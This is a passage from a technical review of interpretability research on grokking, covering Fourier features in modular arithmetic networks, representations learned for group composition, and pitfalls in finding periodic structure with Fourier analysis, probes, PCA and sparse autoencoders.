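| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

At memorisation, the trained networks scored 0.1 per cent or less at every noise level. Their hidden layers were therefore far from random when they finished fitting the training data, which favours the account of He and colleagues over one in which the first stage involves almost no feature learning. Wrong answers damage the rebuilt networks much less than the trained ones, so their main effect is to stop the network from cleaning up its waves. The test can't show that the starting weights determined which frequencies won, because Swaroop did not compare the final frequencies with the initial ones.

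Other networks look much more like Tian's first stage. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether features can improve while the training loss stays level. They tracked the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' outputs that depends only on a + b. For p = 31, random numbers would score about 0.03. Even the ideal squaring network scores only 0.4, because its neurons also produce the unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.

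They trained 20 networks of 512 ReLU neurons on 80 per cent of the table and fixed their measurement window, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, before the runs began. Within the window:

- every network answered all its training pairs correctly;
- the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8 per cent;
- the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12;
- accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent.

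A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of only 22 per cent on the right answer, so the loss could have fallen much further. It stayed level because each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient, and weight decay pulls them back. This unusual training rule is related to Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of the different directions in a gradient. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan gave deeper networks a more ordinary normalised gradient for the hidden weights, those networks still generalised, but the loss kept falling as they did.

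The features also became useful before the network's own output layer could use them well. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons at intervals during training, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500 in every run, while the network's own output layer took between 9,631 and 11,665 updates to do so.

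The plateau in the loss is harder to reproduce than the learning. Nine of ten one-layer runs at p = 23 met a related set of criteria, but no runs did at p = 47, 61 or 101. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that features and accuracy can improve during a plateau, though only from specially constructed starting weights. For p = 101, one of their theorems applies only to networks with more than 515,000 hidden neurons. The Fourier fraction doesn't measure whether each neuron has a single frequency, so these runs don't test the competition within neurons.

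The contrast with Swaroop's networks probably comes from the starting weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan started the first layer with very large weights. Large weights take many updates to change direction, so a network can fit its examples before its features have moved much. This suggests that the two accounts of the first stage apply to different starting conditions.

### Other learning rules

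The number of frequencies also depends on the learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared learning rules on addition modulo 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They used backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, with the Adam optimiser as the baseline. The main alternative was deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the right answer and sends corrections to every layer. Each layer then learns from the resulting change in its own activity.

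Networks trained with backpropagation and with deep feedback control both added numbers by representing them as positions on circles. Of 15 possible frequencies, the networks needed an average of 6.7 with backpropagation and 9.3 with deep feedback control. These counts are how many of the strongest frequencies in the input weights had to be kept to recover 95 per cent of a network's accuracy.

The two methods differ in several ways, so Sager and colleagues also tested a single change to backpropagation. They rescaled the gradient of each neuron in the first hidden layer so that all the gradients were the same size. This raised the number of neurons in effective use from 154 to 254 of 256, by a measure based on the strength of the neurons' output connections. It also spread the computation over more frequencies. When only the six strongest frequencies were kept, accuracy was 86 per cent in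 the reference network and 69 per cent in the equalised one.

Weight decay explains much of the difference. A neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough relative to its weight decay, and in the reference network about 84 neurons have gradients too small for this. Sager and colleagues got the same spread by rescaling each neuron's weight decay without changing the gradients. The reference network used almost all its neurons equally when it had memorised the training data, then concentrated on fewer during the delay before it generalised. This fits the pruning described by He and colleagues and the survival threshold of Wang and colleagues, though Sager and colleagues measured the pruning of neurons, not of the frequencies inside them.

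Networks trained with feedback alignment or sign-SGD fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight remained in directions that have no effect on the training answers. It averaged 5 to 9 for the rules that led to generalisation and 26 to 135 for those that did not. Their explanation is that weight decay normally removes this weight, but an inaccurate learning signal keeps adding it back.

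### Shorter delays through architecture

If oversized weights or activations cause the delay, an architecture that prevents them should shorten it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this on small transformers trained on 30 per cent of the table for p = 113. The modified transformer rescales its internal vectors to length 1 before and after every step. It also keeps each logit between −10 and 10, so it cannot lower its loss by making the logits ever larger.

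With ten seeds per design and a learning rate of 0.0001, the standard transformer took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise. The modified transformer took 2,400 with weight decay and 2,480 without it, and its training and test accuracy rose together. Much of the standard transformer's delay came from the low learning rate. At 0.0006, the standard transformer took 7,800 epochs, and the modified transformer took 1,560 with weight decay and 820 without it. Limiting the logits alone did not remove the delay.

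The faster networks still used waves. In the runs Yildirim reports, keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99 per cent accuracy. Weight decay therefore isn't necessary for waves if something else limits the size of the signals. It made the waves less clean here. The strongest frequency explained at most 29 per cent of the variance in the hidden neurons with weight decay, and up to 63 per cent without it. This is hard to explain if weight decay does all the pruning.

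Yildirim also fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally. With only that change, a standard transformer generalised without a delay in all ten runs. But using vectors of length 1 does not help on every task. On combining permutations of five objects, the transformer with these vectors memorised the training data and failed to generalise in every run, while the standard one generalised in eight out of ten.

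### The same structure without backpropagation

Mallinar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, found the same structure in a model without neurons, the recursive feature machine. It is a kernel method, which means it predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to the training examples. After fitting the data, it calculates how sensitive its predictions are to each part of the input and summarises this in a matrix. It then uses the matrix to redefine similarity and fits the data again. After several rounds, the model groks modular addition.

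The matrix develops nearly circulant blocks. In a circulant matrix, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The Fourier waves are the patterns that such a matrix only rescales, for the same reason as for the shifts of Wang and colleagues.

Therefore, neither backpropagation nor competition within neurons can be the basic reason for the waves. The common factor is the symmetry of the task. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and nothing in a learner that starts out treating all the numbers alike would break this pattern. With training on the whole table, symmetry would make the blocks exactly circulant. More interestingly, the structure also emerges from incomplete data.

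But symmetry doesn't explain why each neuron has one frequency. A circulant matrix can contain every frequency at once, and a recursive feature machine has no neurons to specialise. The machine also uses gradients of a kind, since it measures how predictions change with the input. The result therefore leaves less for theories of gradient descent to explain, but they still have to account for why each neuron settles on one wave, which wave that is and how long it takes.

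### Experiments that would separate the theories

The clearest conflict is over why a network covers many frequencies. By the margin theorem, the best solution needs all of them. In the account of He and colleagues, they appear because different frequencies come to dominate different neurons, depending on the starting weights. Both explanations predict full coverage in wide networks with random starting weights. A test could instead train squaring neurons modulo 23 from weights in which three frequencies begin far ahead and the other eight are barely present. If training with a small L2,3 penalty eventually strengthens the other eight, the margin matters in practice. If the network settles on three, the starting weights decide the outcome and training doesn't reach the solution the theorem describes.

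The accounts also differ on whether neurons affect which frequencies other neurons learn. In the lottery account, each neuron settles on a frequency independently, at least early in training. In the theories of Kunin and colleagues and of Tian, later neurons respond to the error that remains. One could test this by replacing every neuron of a particular frequency, partway through training, with new neurons that have small random weights. If frequency depends only on the starting weights, the new neurons will spread over all the frequencies. If they respond to the remaining error, most of them will learn the missing frequency.

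To settle the dispute about memorisation, researchers could repeat Swaroop's rebuilding test at the moment of memorisation on networks that differ only in the size of their starting weights. If accuracy falls from around 85 per cent to chance as the first layer's starting weights get larger, each account of the first stage is right for its own range of weight sizes. High accuracy at every size would count against Tian's account of the first stage, even for networks like those of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan.

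## Modular multiplication and other groups

Multiplication modulo a prime can also be represented on circles, but the numbers are in a different order around them than for addition. Permutations need matrices instead of angles because the order of the two inputs affects the result.

### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Every prime p has at least one generator, a number whose powers run through all the nonzero residues. For p = 7, one generator is 3:

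| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| cos(2π × exponent/6) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

To multiply two numbers, we add their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 5, which matches 12 mod 7. The exponents wrap around at p − 1, which is 6 here, because 3⁶ = 1. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is therefore the same as adding their discrete logarithms modulo p − 1. Zero has no discrete logarithm, so a network has to handle zero's row and column of the multiplication table separately.

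With one-hot inputs, a network can place the numbers on a circle by exponent as easily as by size. But plotting the weights in numerical order hides the wave. The bottom row of the table jumps up and down, but sorted by exponent, its values form one smooth cycle: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. An ordinary Fourier transform doesn't reveal the circle either, because the cosine and sine of the exponent together have exactly the same strength at every nonzero frequency, which follows from a classical result on Gauss sums.

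*The Discrete-Log Clock* reports waves of this kind in the embeddings of transformers that had learned multiplication. For ten primes from 59 to 113, the relabelled spectra had four to seven key frequencies. At p = 113, about 80 per cent of the random seeds gave this result, and the frequencies differed between runs.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for the waves in how the weights changed during training instead of in the final weights. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on half of the table for p = 97. Xu found the directions in which the attention weights changed most over 20 consecutive steps, shifted the weights slightly along each direction, and measured how much the network's response to each input pair changed. Averaging these changes over all pairs with the same product gave one value per product.

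With the numbers in their usual order, the strongest frequency accounted for 5.4 per cent of the variation along the leading direction, compared with about 2 per cent if the variation were spread evenly across frequencies, and the top three directions peaked at scattered frequencies. With the numbers in order of exponent, all three directions peaked at frequency 29, which accounted for 32 per cent of the variation along the leading direction. Apart from leaving out zero, the relabelling only reorders the same averages, so it cannot create a shared peak in all three directions unless the pattern is already there. As a control, Xu applied the same relabelling to addition, and the peaks shrank to between 20 and 30 per cent of their former size.

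A weak peak in this measurement is poor evidence that waves are absent. Subtraction has the same symmetry as addition, yet its leading directions were no more concentrated than the less important ones.

### Polynomials

Relabelling also makes some polynomials easy. Xu's networks learned a² + b², which is addition with each number relabelled as its square. They failed on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, and Power and colleagues' networks had failed on x³ + xy² + y. None of these three polynomials can be written as a function of one input plus or times a function of the other, so relabelling the inputs can't turn any of them into addition or multiplication. Three failures are too few to establish a rule, though, and better training settings might change the result.

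Even tables that reduce to addition can need more data. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports experiments modulo 97 in which networks trained on 30 per cent of the table learned a + b, a − b and ab, but scored less than 4 per cent on 2a + b, 2a − b, 2a + 3b and 2a − 3b. With half the table, networks learned all four, and those that had first learned a + b could do so with only 30 per cent. A likely reason is that transformers usually use the same embedding for both inputs. To compute 2a + b at frequency k, the network needs b on the circle for k and a on the circle for 2k, so the embedding must contain both circles.

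Gromov suggests measuring the difficulty of a modular function by the smallest share of its table that a network can generalise from. In Gromov's experiments, this share fell as the modulus p grew.

How the trained networks compute a² + b² is mostly unknown. Xu tried five ways of ordering the inputs and outputs, and none gave a dominant frequency. Since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, the networks might combine addition and multiplication. Products of waves from those two tasks raised the share of variance Xu could explain, but only from 4 to 16 per cent.

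### Adding more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the margin theorem for two numbers to sums of n numbers modulo a prime p. In their networks, each neuron has separate weights for every input and raises its weighted sum to the power n. They proved that if the network has at least

4^(n−1) × (p − 1)

neurons, then the solution with the largest margin has one frequency in each neuron, uses every frequency, and gives each neuron an output phase equal to the sum of its n input phases. As before, this holds for a particular measure of the size of the weights.

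The theorem requires four times as many neurons for each extra number. For p = 47, that is 184 neurons for two numbers, 736 for three, 2,944 for four and 11,776 for five.

The growth comes from having to build products out of powers. Expanding the score cos(w_k(a₁ + … + a_n − c)) gives 2^n products, each with one sine or cosine for every input. A neuron can't multiply n quantities directly, but a combination of powers can:

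4uv = (u + v)² − (u − v)²

24uvw = (u + v + w)³ − (u + v − w)³ − (u − v + w)³ − (−u + v + w)³

A product of n factors takes 2^(n−1) neurons, so a product of two takes two and a product of three takes four. Each additional input doubles both the number of products and the number of neurons per product.

Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. Nearly every neuron ended with a single frequency, and the 23 frequencies were almost equally common, as the theorem predicts.

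They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and it covers only one network design. Huang and Li's sine networks, for example, need two neurons for a sum of any length. The formula gives about 275 billion neurons for adding 16 numbers modulo 257, yet Saxena and colleagues trained ordinary-sized transformers to do this. Unlike a network with a single hidden layer, a network with several layers can add the numbers a few at a time.

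Li and colleagues also report that the delay before generalisation shrinks as the number of inputs rises from two to five. They lowered p from 97 to 5 at the same time to keep the tables roughly similar in size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

### When order matters

The residues modulo p form a group under addition, and the nonzero residues form a group under multiplication. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the answer in these two groups, but it can in a group of permutations, which are the ways of rearranging a list.

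Let S swap the items in places 1 and 2, and let T swap those in places 2 and 3. Applying S to ABC gives BAC, and then applying T gives BCA. Applying T to ABC first and then S gives CAB.

Matrices can record this. Put the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each permutation then corresponds to a reflection or rotation of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes:

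| Permutation | Top row | Bottom row | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| S | −1/2, √3/2 | √3/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| T | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 |
| S, then T | −1/2, √3/2 | −√3/2, −1/2 | −1 |
| T, then S | −1/2, −√3/2 | √3/2, −1/2 | −1 |

Multiplying the matrix for T by the matrix for S gives a clockwise rotation of 120 degrees, while multiplying in the opposite order gives an anticlockwise one.

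A representation, written ρ, assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that the group's operation becomes matrix multiplication. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. To score a possible answer c to the product ab, we compute the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, this matrix is the 2×2 identity, and its trace is 2. Every wrong answer scores 0 or −1.

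The circle is a special case that arises for addition modulo p, where ρ(a) is a rotation through the angle w_k a and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

### Multiplying matrices or tracking items

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn any group's operation by storing the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in their embeddings, multiplying them in the hidden layer and reading off traces at the output. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained to compose permutations of five items, a group with 120 elements. Their main network used two representations. The sign representation is +1 or −1 according to whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices that permute the five corners of a regular four-dimensional simplex, just as permutations of three items move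 the corners of a triangle in the plane.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Traces from the standard and sign representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings occupied 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation, and two were never active. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the entries of ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

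Chughtai and colleagues found the same kinds of features in seven groups, in both transformers and simpler networks. The choice of representations varied between runs, so they concluded that the general method is universal but the particular circuits are not. But they did not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices. As with the waves in a + b, finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer doesn't show how the network computed it.

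Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the inputs to individual neurons and found that these took only a handful of distinct values. Each value belonged to a coset, which here is typically the set of all permutations that send a particular item to a particular place. (McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets are a looser version of this idea for modular addition.)

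Suppose a neuron checks whether item 5, which starts in place 5, ends in place 1 after two permutations. It adds one value for each permutation:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first permutation carries item 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second moves the item in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first permutation moves item 5 to place 2 and the second moves the item in place 2 to place 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. The total is zero only when these two places match, and item 5 then ends in place 1. ReLU turns negative totals into zero too, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs to detect those cases. If either neuron is active, item 5 is not in place 1, and the output layer favours answers that put it elsewhere. With 25 such checks, one for each item and place, the network can identify every permutation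 of five items.

Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for the cosets that best fitted each neuron, in 128 networks trained on permutations of five items and 100 trained on permutations of six. More than 99 per cent of the neurons met their criterion for coset structure. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what two partner neurons computed together, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this. The test may distinguish the accounts less well than it seems, because He and colleagues' networks for modular addition, which use waves, also kept perfect accuracy with the absolute value.

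Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from multiplying the permutations' signs (+1 or −1). They attribute the match between logits and traces to counting. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. With three items, this gives 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation, as in the earlier table. The trace score for an answer c is therefore the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that checks items one at a time produces the same logits as one that multiplies matrices, so researchers can't tell from the logits which of the two methods a network uses.

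### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that connects the two accounts. In the standard representation, permutations of five items move the five corners of a regular shape in four dimensions. Each neuron has a pair of corners, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share a direction **a**. For a first factor x, a second factor y and an answer z, the neuron's weights are, up to scale:

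- b · ρ(x)**a** for the first factor;
- −**a** · ρ(y)b′ for the second factor;
- −b · ρ(z)b′ for the answer.

The input weights are the positions of moved corners along the direction **a**, such as the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example with item 5. The inputs cancel when the product xy moves b′ to b, and the output weight is lowest for answers that also move b′ to b. The weights come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, but the network never has to multiply two matrices.

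This also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The standard representation permutes five vectors, so a full circuit takes 5² = 25 neurons. The other needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

To test explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to prove from them that a network is accurate. The simplest proof runs the network on all 14,400 input pairs. It always works, but it requires no understanding. A compact proof replaces most of this computation with the explanation, in four steps:

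1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on its margin for each input pair.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones in the wrong answer's favour.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference, since the real network must get those right.

Under their account, the ideal network treats all input pairs symmetrically, so a single run is enough to check its margin. If the explanation is false, the difference in step 3 is large, which prevents a false guarantee.

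Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks that combined permutations of five items. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave the true accuracy, which averaged 100 per cent. The proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The coset account on its own guaranteed nothing for any network. The matrix account doesn't specify what the ReLU neurons do, so it doesn't determine an ideal network, and they obtained no useful guarantee from it either.

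The coset account identifies which inputs make a neuron's total zero but does not specify the totals for other inputs, so the proof must use the worst case for them. The account is incomplete, but a guarantee of zero does not refute it, and a different proof might derive a stronger guarantee from it.

Many failures of Wu and colleagues' own account had identifiable causes. In some networks, the direction **a** varied between neurons, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had neurons that were constant on cosets and belonged to single representations, so those two properties are not a full explanation.

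Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, much weaker than a tight guarantee.

### A theorem for all finite groups

These studies describe networks after training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training leads to single representations for any finite group. The result extends their earlier account of how frequencies compete inside a neuron.

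With random starting weights, each neuron almost surely ends with one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). If the representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, a neuron's weight for a group element g could combine the 16 entries of ρ(g) in any proportions. After training, the weight has the form **u** · ρ(g)**v**, which depends on only two lists of four numbers, so the neuron's matrix of Fourier coefficients has rank one. The output matrix is also a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For modular addition, this means that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

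The weights that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks satisfy both conditions. But the theorem does not require **u** and **v** to come from a finite set of corners, so it doesn't predict cosets. The cosets may depend on ReLU or weight decay, neither of which is part of the theorem.

The proof assumes that the neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on the whole table. It also assumes that the weight vectors change direction but keep a fixed length during training, and that a separate stage then increases the size of the outputs. Finally, the proof replaces the cross-entropy loss with an approximation that is accurate while the logits are small. He et al. show that the two losses lead to similar weights for a limited time, but the convergence result applies to the approximate loss as training time goes to infinity.

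Which representations dominate also differs between their experiments and earlier ones. For permutations of four items, higher-dimensional representations occupied more of the neurons, apparently because random starting weights give them a larger share. But in Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks for five items, the largest representation, with six dimensions, never appeared in 50 runs.

The guarantee of perfect accuracy is narrower still, covering only commutative groups in which no representation other than the trivial one is its own conjugate. Every commutative group with an even number of elements has a nontrivial representation with values +1 and −1, which is its own conjugate. This excludes multiplication of the nonzero residues modulo an odd prime p, since that group has p − 1 elements, an even number. The networks still reached perfect accuracy in experiments on a non-commutative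 group of 21 elements. Like the margin theorem, the guarantee does not explain generalisation to unseen pairs, because training uses the whole table.

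## Finding periodic structure that is not known in advance

Anyone who analyses a modular addition network knows the order of the inputs and the modulus. In a network trained on something else, both may be unknown. The usual tools can then miss real waves or produce waves from data that never repeat.

### Fourier analysis needs an order and a range

A Fourier transform needs its values in the right order and equally spaced. The wrong order hides periodic structure, which is why a network that does modular multiplication looks disordered until someone relabels its inputs by discrete logarithm. Trying every order is impractical for all but the smallest sets, since even 12 inputs have almost 20 million circular arrangements.

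If the inputs already lie on a visible circle, the analyst can read their order from it. For addition modulo 7 at frequency 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and each number is 4 more than the last (modulo 7). For multiplication modulo 7, the order might be 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each number is 3 times the last (modulo 7). A constant difference suggests addition, and a constant ratio suggests multiplication. This method only works on one circle at a time, and Rangamani found that circles of similar strength are hard to separate without a Fourier transform.

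The range matters too, because the transform measures only waves that make a whole number of turns within it. Suppose an activation is a wave with a period of 7, and the analyst records it for the numbers 0 to 99. The wave makes 14.3 turns, so the transform spreads its strength over several frequencies, with about 76 per cent at frequency 14, 12 per cent at 15 and the rest elsewhere. This is called leakage. The peak at 14 also suggests a period of 100/14, or 7.14, instead of 7. Dropping the last two numbers leaves exactly 14 turns, which puts all the strength at frequency 14. An analyst who doesn't know the period can try ranges of several lengths and look for the sharpest peak.

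Leakage can also make data with no period look periodic. The transform treats the end of the list as if it joined the beginning, which turns a long straight line into a sawtooth. It then assigns 61 per cent of the line's variation to frequency 1 and 15 per cent to frequency 2. Doubling the range reveals the error, because the line's apparent period doubles while a real period would stay the same.

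Shuffling the list and repeating the transform is a weaker check than comparing the list with a smooth pattern that doesn't repeat. Shuffling only tests whether the order matters, and order also matters in a straight line, which isn't periodic.

### Fitting a circle with a probe

A linear probe finds the weighted sums of activations that best match known labels. To look for a circle of months, the analyst numbers the months m = 0 to 11 and trains the probe to output cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12).

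The probe will almost certainly succeed, whether or not there is a circle. If each month has one activation vector of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,096 adjustable weights for the cosine and only 12 values to match. It fits them exactly unless the 12 vectors are linearly dependent. It would fit just as well with the months in any other order, or with 12 random vectors.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circular representations of days and months in language models. To avoid overfitting, they reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting a probe. This restricts the probe much more for months than for days. Once we subtract the average, seven days can differ in at most six independent directions. If all five components separate the days, the probe will reproduce on average 5/6 of the variance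 of an arbitrary labelling, so a close fit to the days is unremarkable. For months, which can differ in up to eleven directions, the figure is 5/11.

Held-out data give a more demanding test. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) fits a probe based on sine waves to six days of the week, uses it to predict the seventh, and repeats this for each day. It reports high accuracy in all the models it examines. A probe that only memorised its examples would fail, because six unrelated vectors contain no information about the seventh.

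The analyst should also repeat the test with shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a quite different kind of probe, permuting the training labels while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. Any accuracy that remains must come from the label balance or the fitting procedure. For days of the week, the analyst can test every circular order, because seven items have only 360. The calendar order should fit held-out days better than nearly all the others.

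Passing these tests shows that the angle is available in the activations, but the circle may still be a minor part of them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout. The quantity a probe recovers can therefore lie inside a much larger curved structure that the probe does not capture.

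### Principal components that look like waves

Principal component analysis needs no labels, so it is attractive when the structure is unknown. But it produces oscillating components from almost any data that change slowly, and from copies of one signal shifted in time. In neuroscience, these components are easy to mistake for rhythms in the brain. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's demonstration of this effect.

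Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the case of a random walk, where each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. A random walk has no period. With n steps in a space of many more than n dimensions, the walk's position along the k-th component at step t is nevertheless proportional to

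cos(πkt/n),

and for long walks that component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component is half a turn of a cosine, with 61 per cent of the variance, and the second is a full turn, with 15 per cent. These are the same percentages that the Fourier transform gives for a straight line. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

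The waves come from the similarity between neighbouring positions. The components depend on a matrix that records how similar the positions are at each pair of times. Its inverse is very simple, with 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side and zeros elsewhere, apart from one corner. Multiplying a list by this inverse compares each value with its two neighbours. Waves are the patterns that this operation only rescales, by a factor of

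2(1 − cos(πk/n)),

which is smallest for the slowest waves. Inverting the matrix again makes the slowest waves the largest components.

A real circle needs two components with the same frequency and equal strength, a quarter of a turn apart. In a random walk, the first component has half the frequency of the second and four times its variance, so plotting one against the other traces an open arc. The walk's apparent periods, unlike those of a real circle, are also proportional to the recording length n, so recording for twice as long doubles them.

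Neither difference helps when the order is cyclic, as with the days of the week. If the vectors of adjacent days are similar, and equally so all the way round the week, the leading components will usually be a matching sine and cosine. The vectors then do form a circle, but it may only reflect which words occur in similar texts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) constructs artificial documents in which neighbouring months tend to occur together. That alone gives the correlations between months a two-dimensional structure, before any network has learned to calculate with dates.

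### Looking for loops

Persistent homology, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used to estimate Betti numbers, joins points at gradually increasing distances and tracks the holes that appear and close. It doesn't require knowing the points' order or period. For 12 points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at a distance of 0.52, when neighbours join. It closes at 1.73, when points four places apart join into triangles that fill it in. A hole that persists over such a wide range of distances is unlikely to be noise.

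Finding a loop doesn't show what varies around it or whether later layers use it. Modulo a prime, the circles for all frequencies contain the same points in different orders, so the method can't distinguish between frequencies. It can also miss periodic structure that has no hole, such as the disc of midpoints in the Pizza algorithm.

### Why sparse autoencoders break circles into pieces

Many researchers search for features without labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation accurately as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The strength of each direction is usually zero or positive. The method suits features that are either absent or present to some degree along one direction.

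A circle is different, because every point on it needs two coordinates. To reproduce the points exactly, the autoencoder must keep two directions active almost everywhere. It can halve this cost by placing N directions evenly round the circle and using only the nearest one. The share of the variance lost is then

½ × [1 − sin(2π/N)/(2π/N)].

This is 5 per cent with 8 directions and less than 1 per cent with 20. A large dictionary has ample room for 20 directions, so training favours this arrangement, known as tiling. Each direction detects one stretch of the circle. The analyst finds a feature for Tuesday and another for Wednesday, with no sign that they belong to the same circle.

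*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) attributes tiling to how the method counts active directions. Representing a b-dimensional feature faithfully takes b active directions, while approximating it locally takes one. If the number of active directions is limited, the best solution covers a curve with many local detectors. The paper concludes that the large number of detectors comes from the method, not the network.

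Sparse autoencoders can also fail on features that have one direction each. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a network stores three features in two numbers, with two features at opposite ends of the same axis. If those two features have values 1.0 and 0.8, the network stores their difference, 0.2, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0. They prove that full recovery is guaranteed when features are extremely sparse, so that two are rarely active together, but not in general. A feature's absence from the autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

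Regrouping the directions after training can repair tiling. Engels and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of directions in a dictionary, linked the pairs above a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. With 20 directions evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.95, so a chain of neighbours connects even directions on opposite sides. Engels and colleagues then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the result. For some clusters in GPT-2, an early language model, the plot was a circle.

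The threshold has to suit the spacing of the tiles. If it is too high, the chain breaks and the circle splits again, and if it is too low, the cluster includes unrelated features.

### Blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues instead apply sparsity to blocks, each containing several dictionary directions. The coordinates within a block can be positive or negative. For each activation, two of their three versions keep a fixed number of blocks, those with the longest coordinate vectors, and set the rest to zero. A circle counts as one block however many of the block's directions it uses, so splitting it into several features no longer makes the representation sparser. The length of the block's coordinate vector measures how strongly the feature is present, and the vector's direction gives the position on the circle.

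The analyst has to choose the block size without knowing the dimension of the features. Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so it can't be used to choose the size. Fel and colleagues instead used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. On the image model DINOv3, their version with perpendicular directions gave the shortest descriptions when each block had two to four directions. When they allowed 16 directions per block, the average block effectively used only about three.

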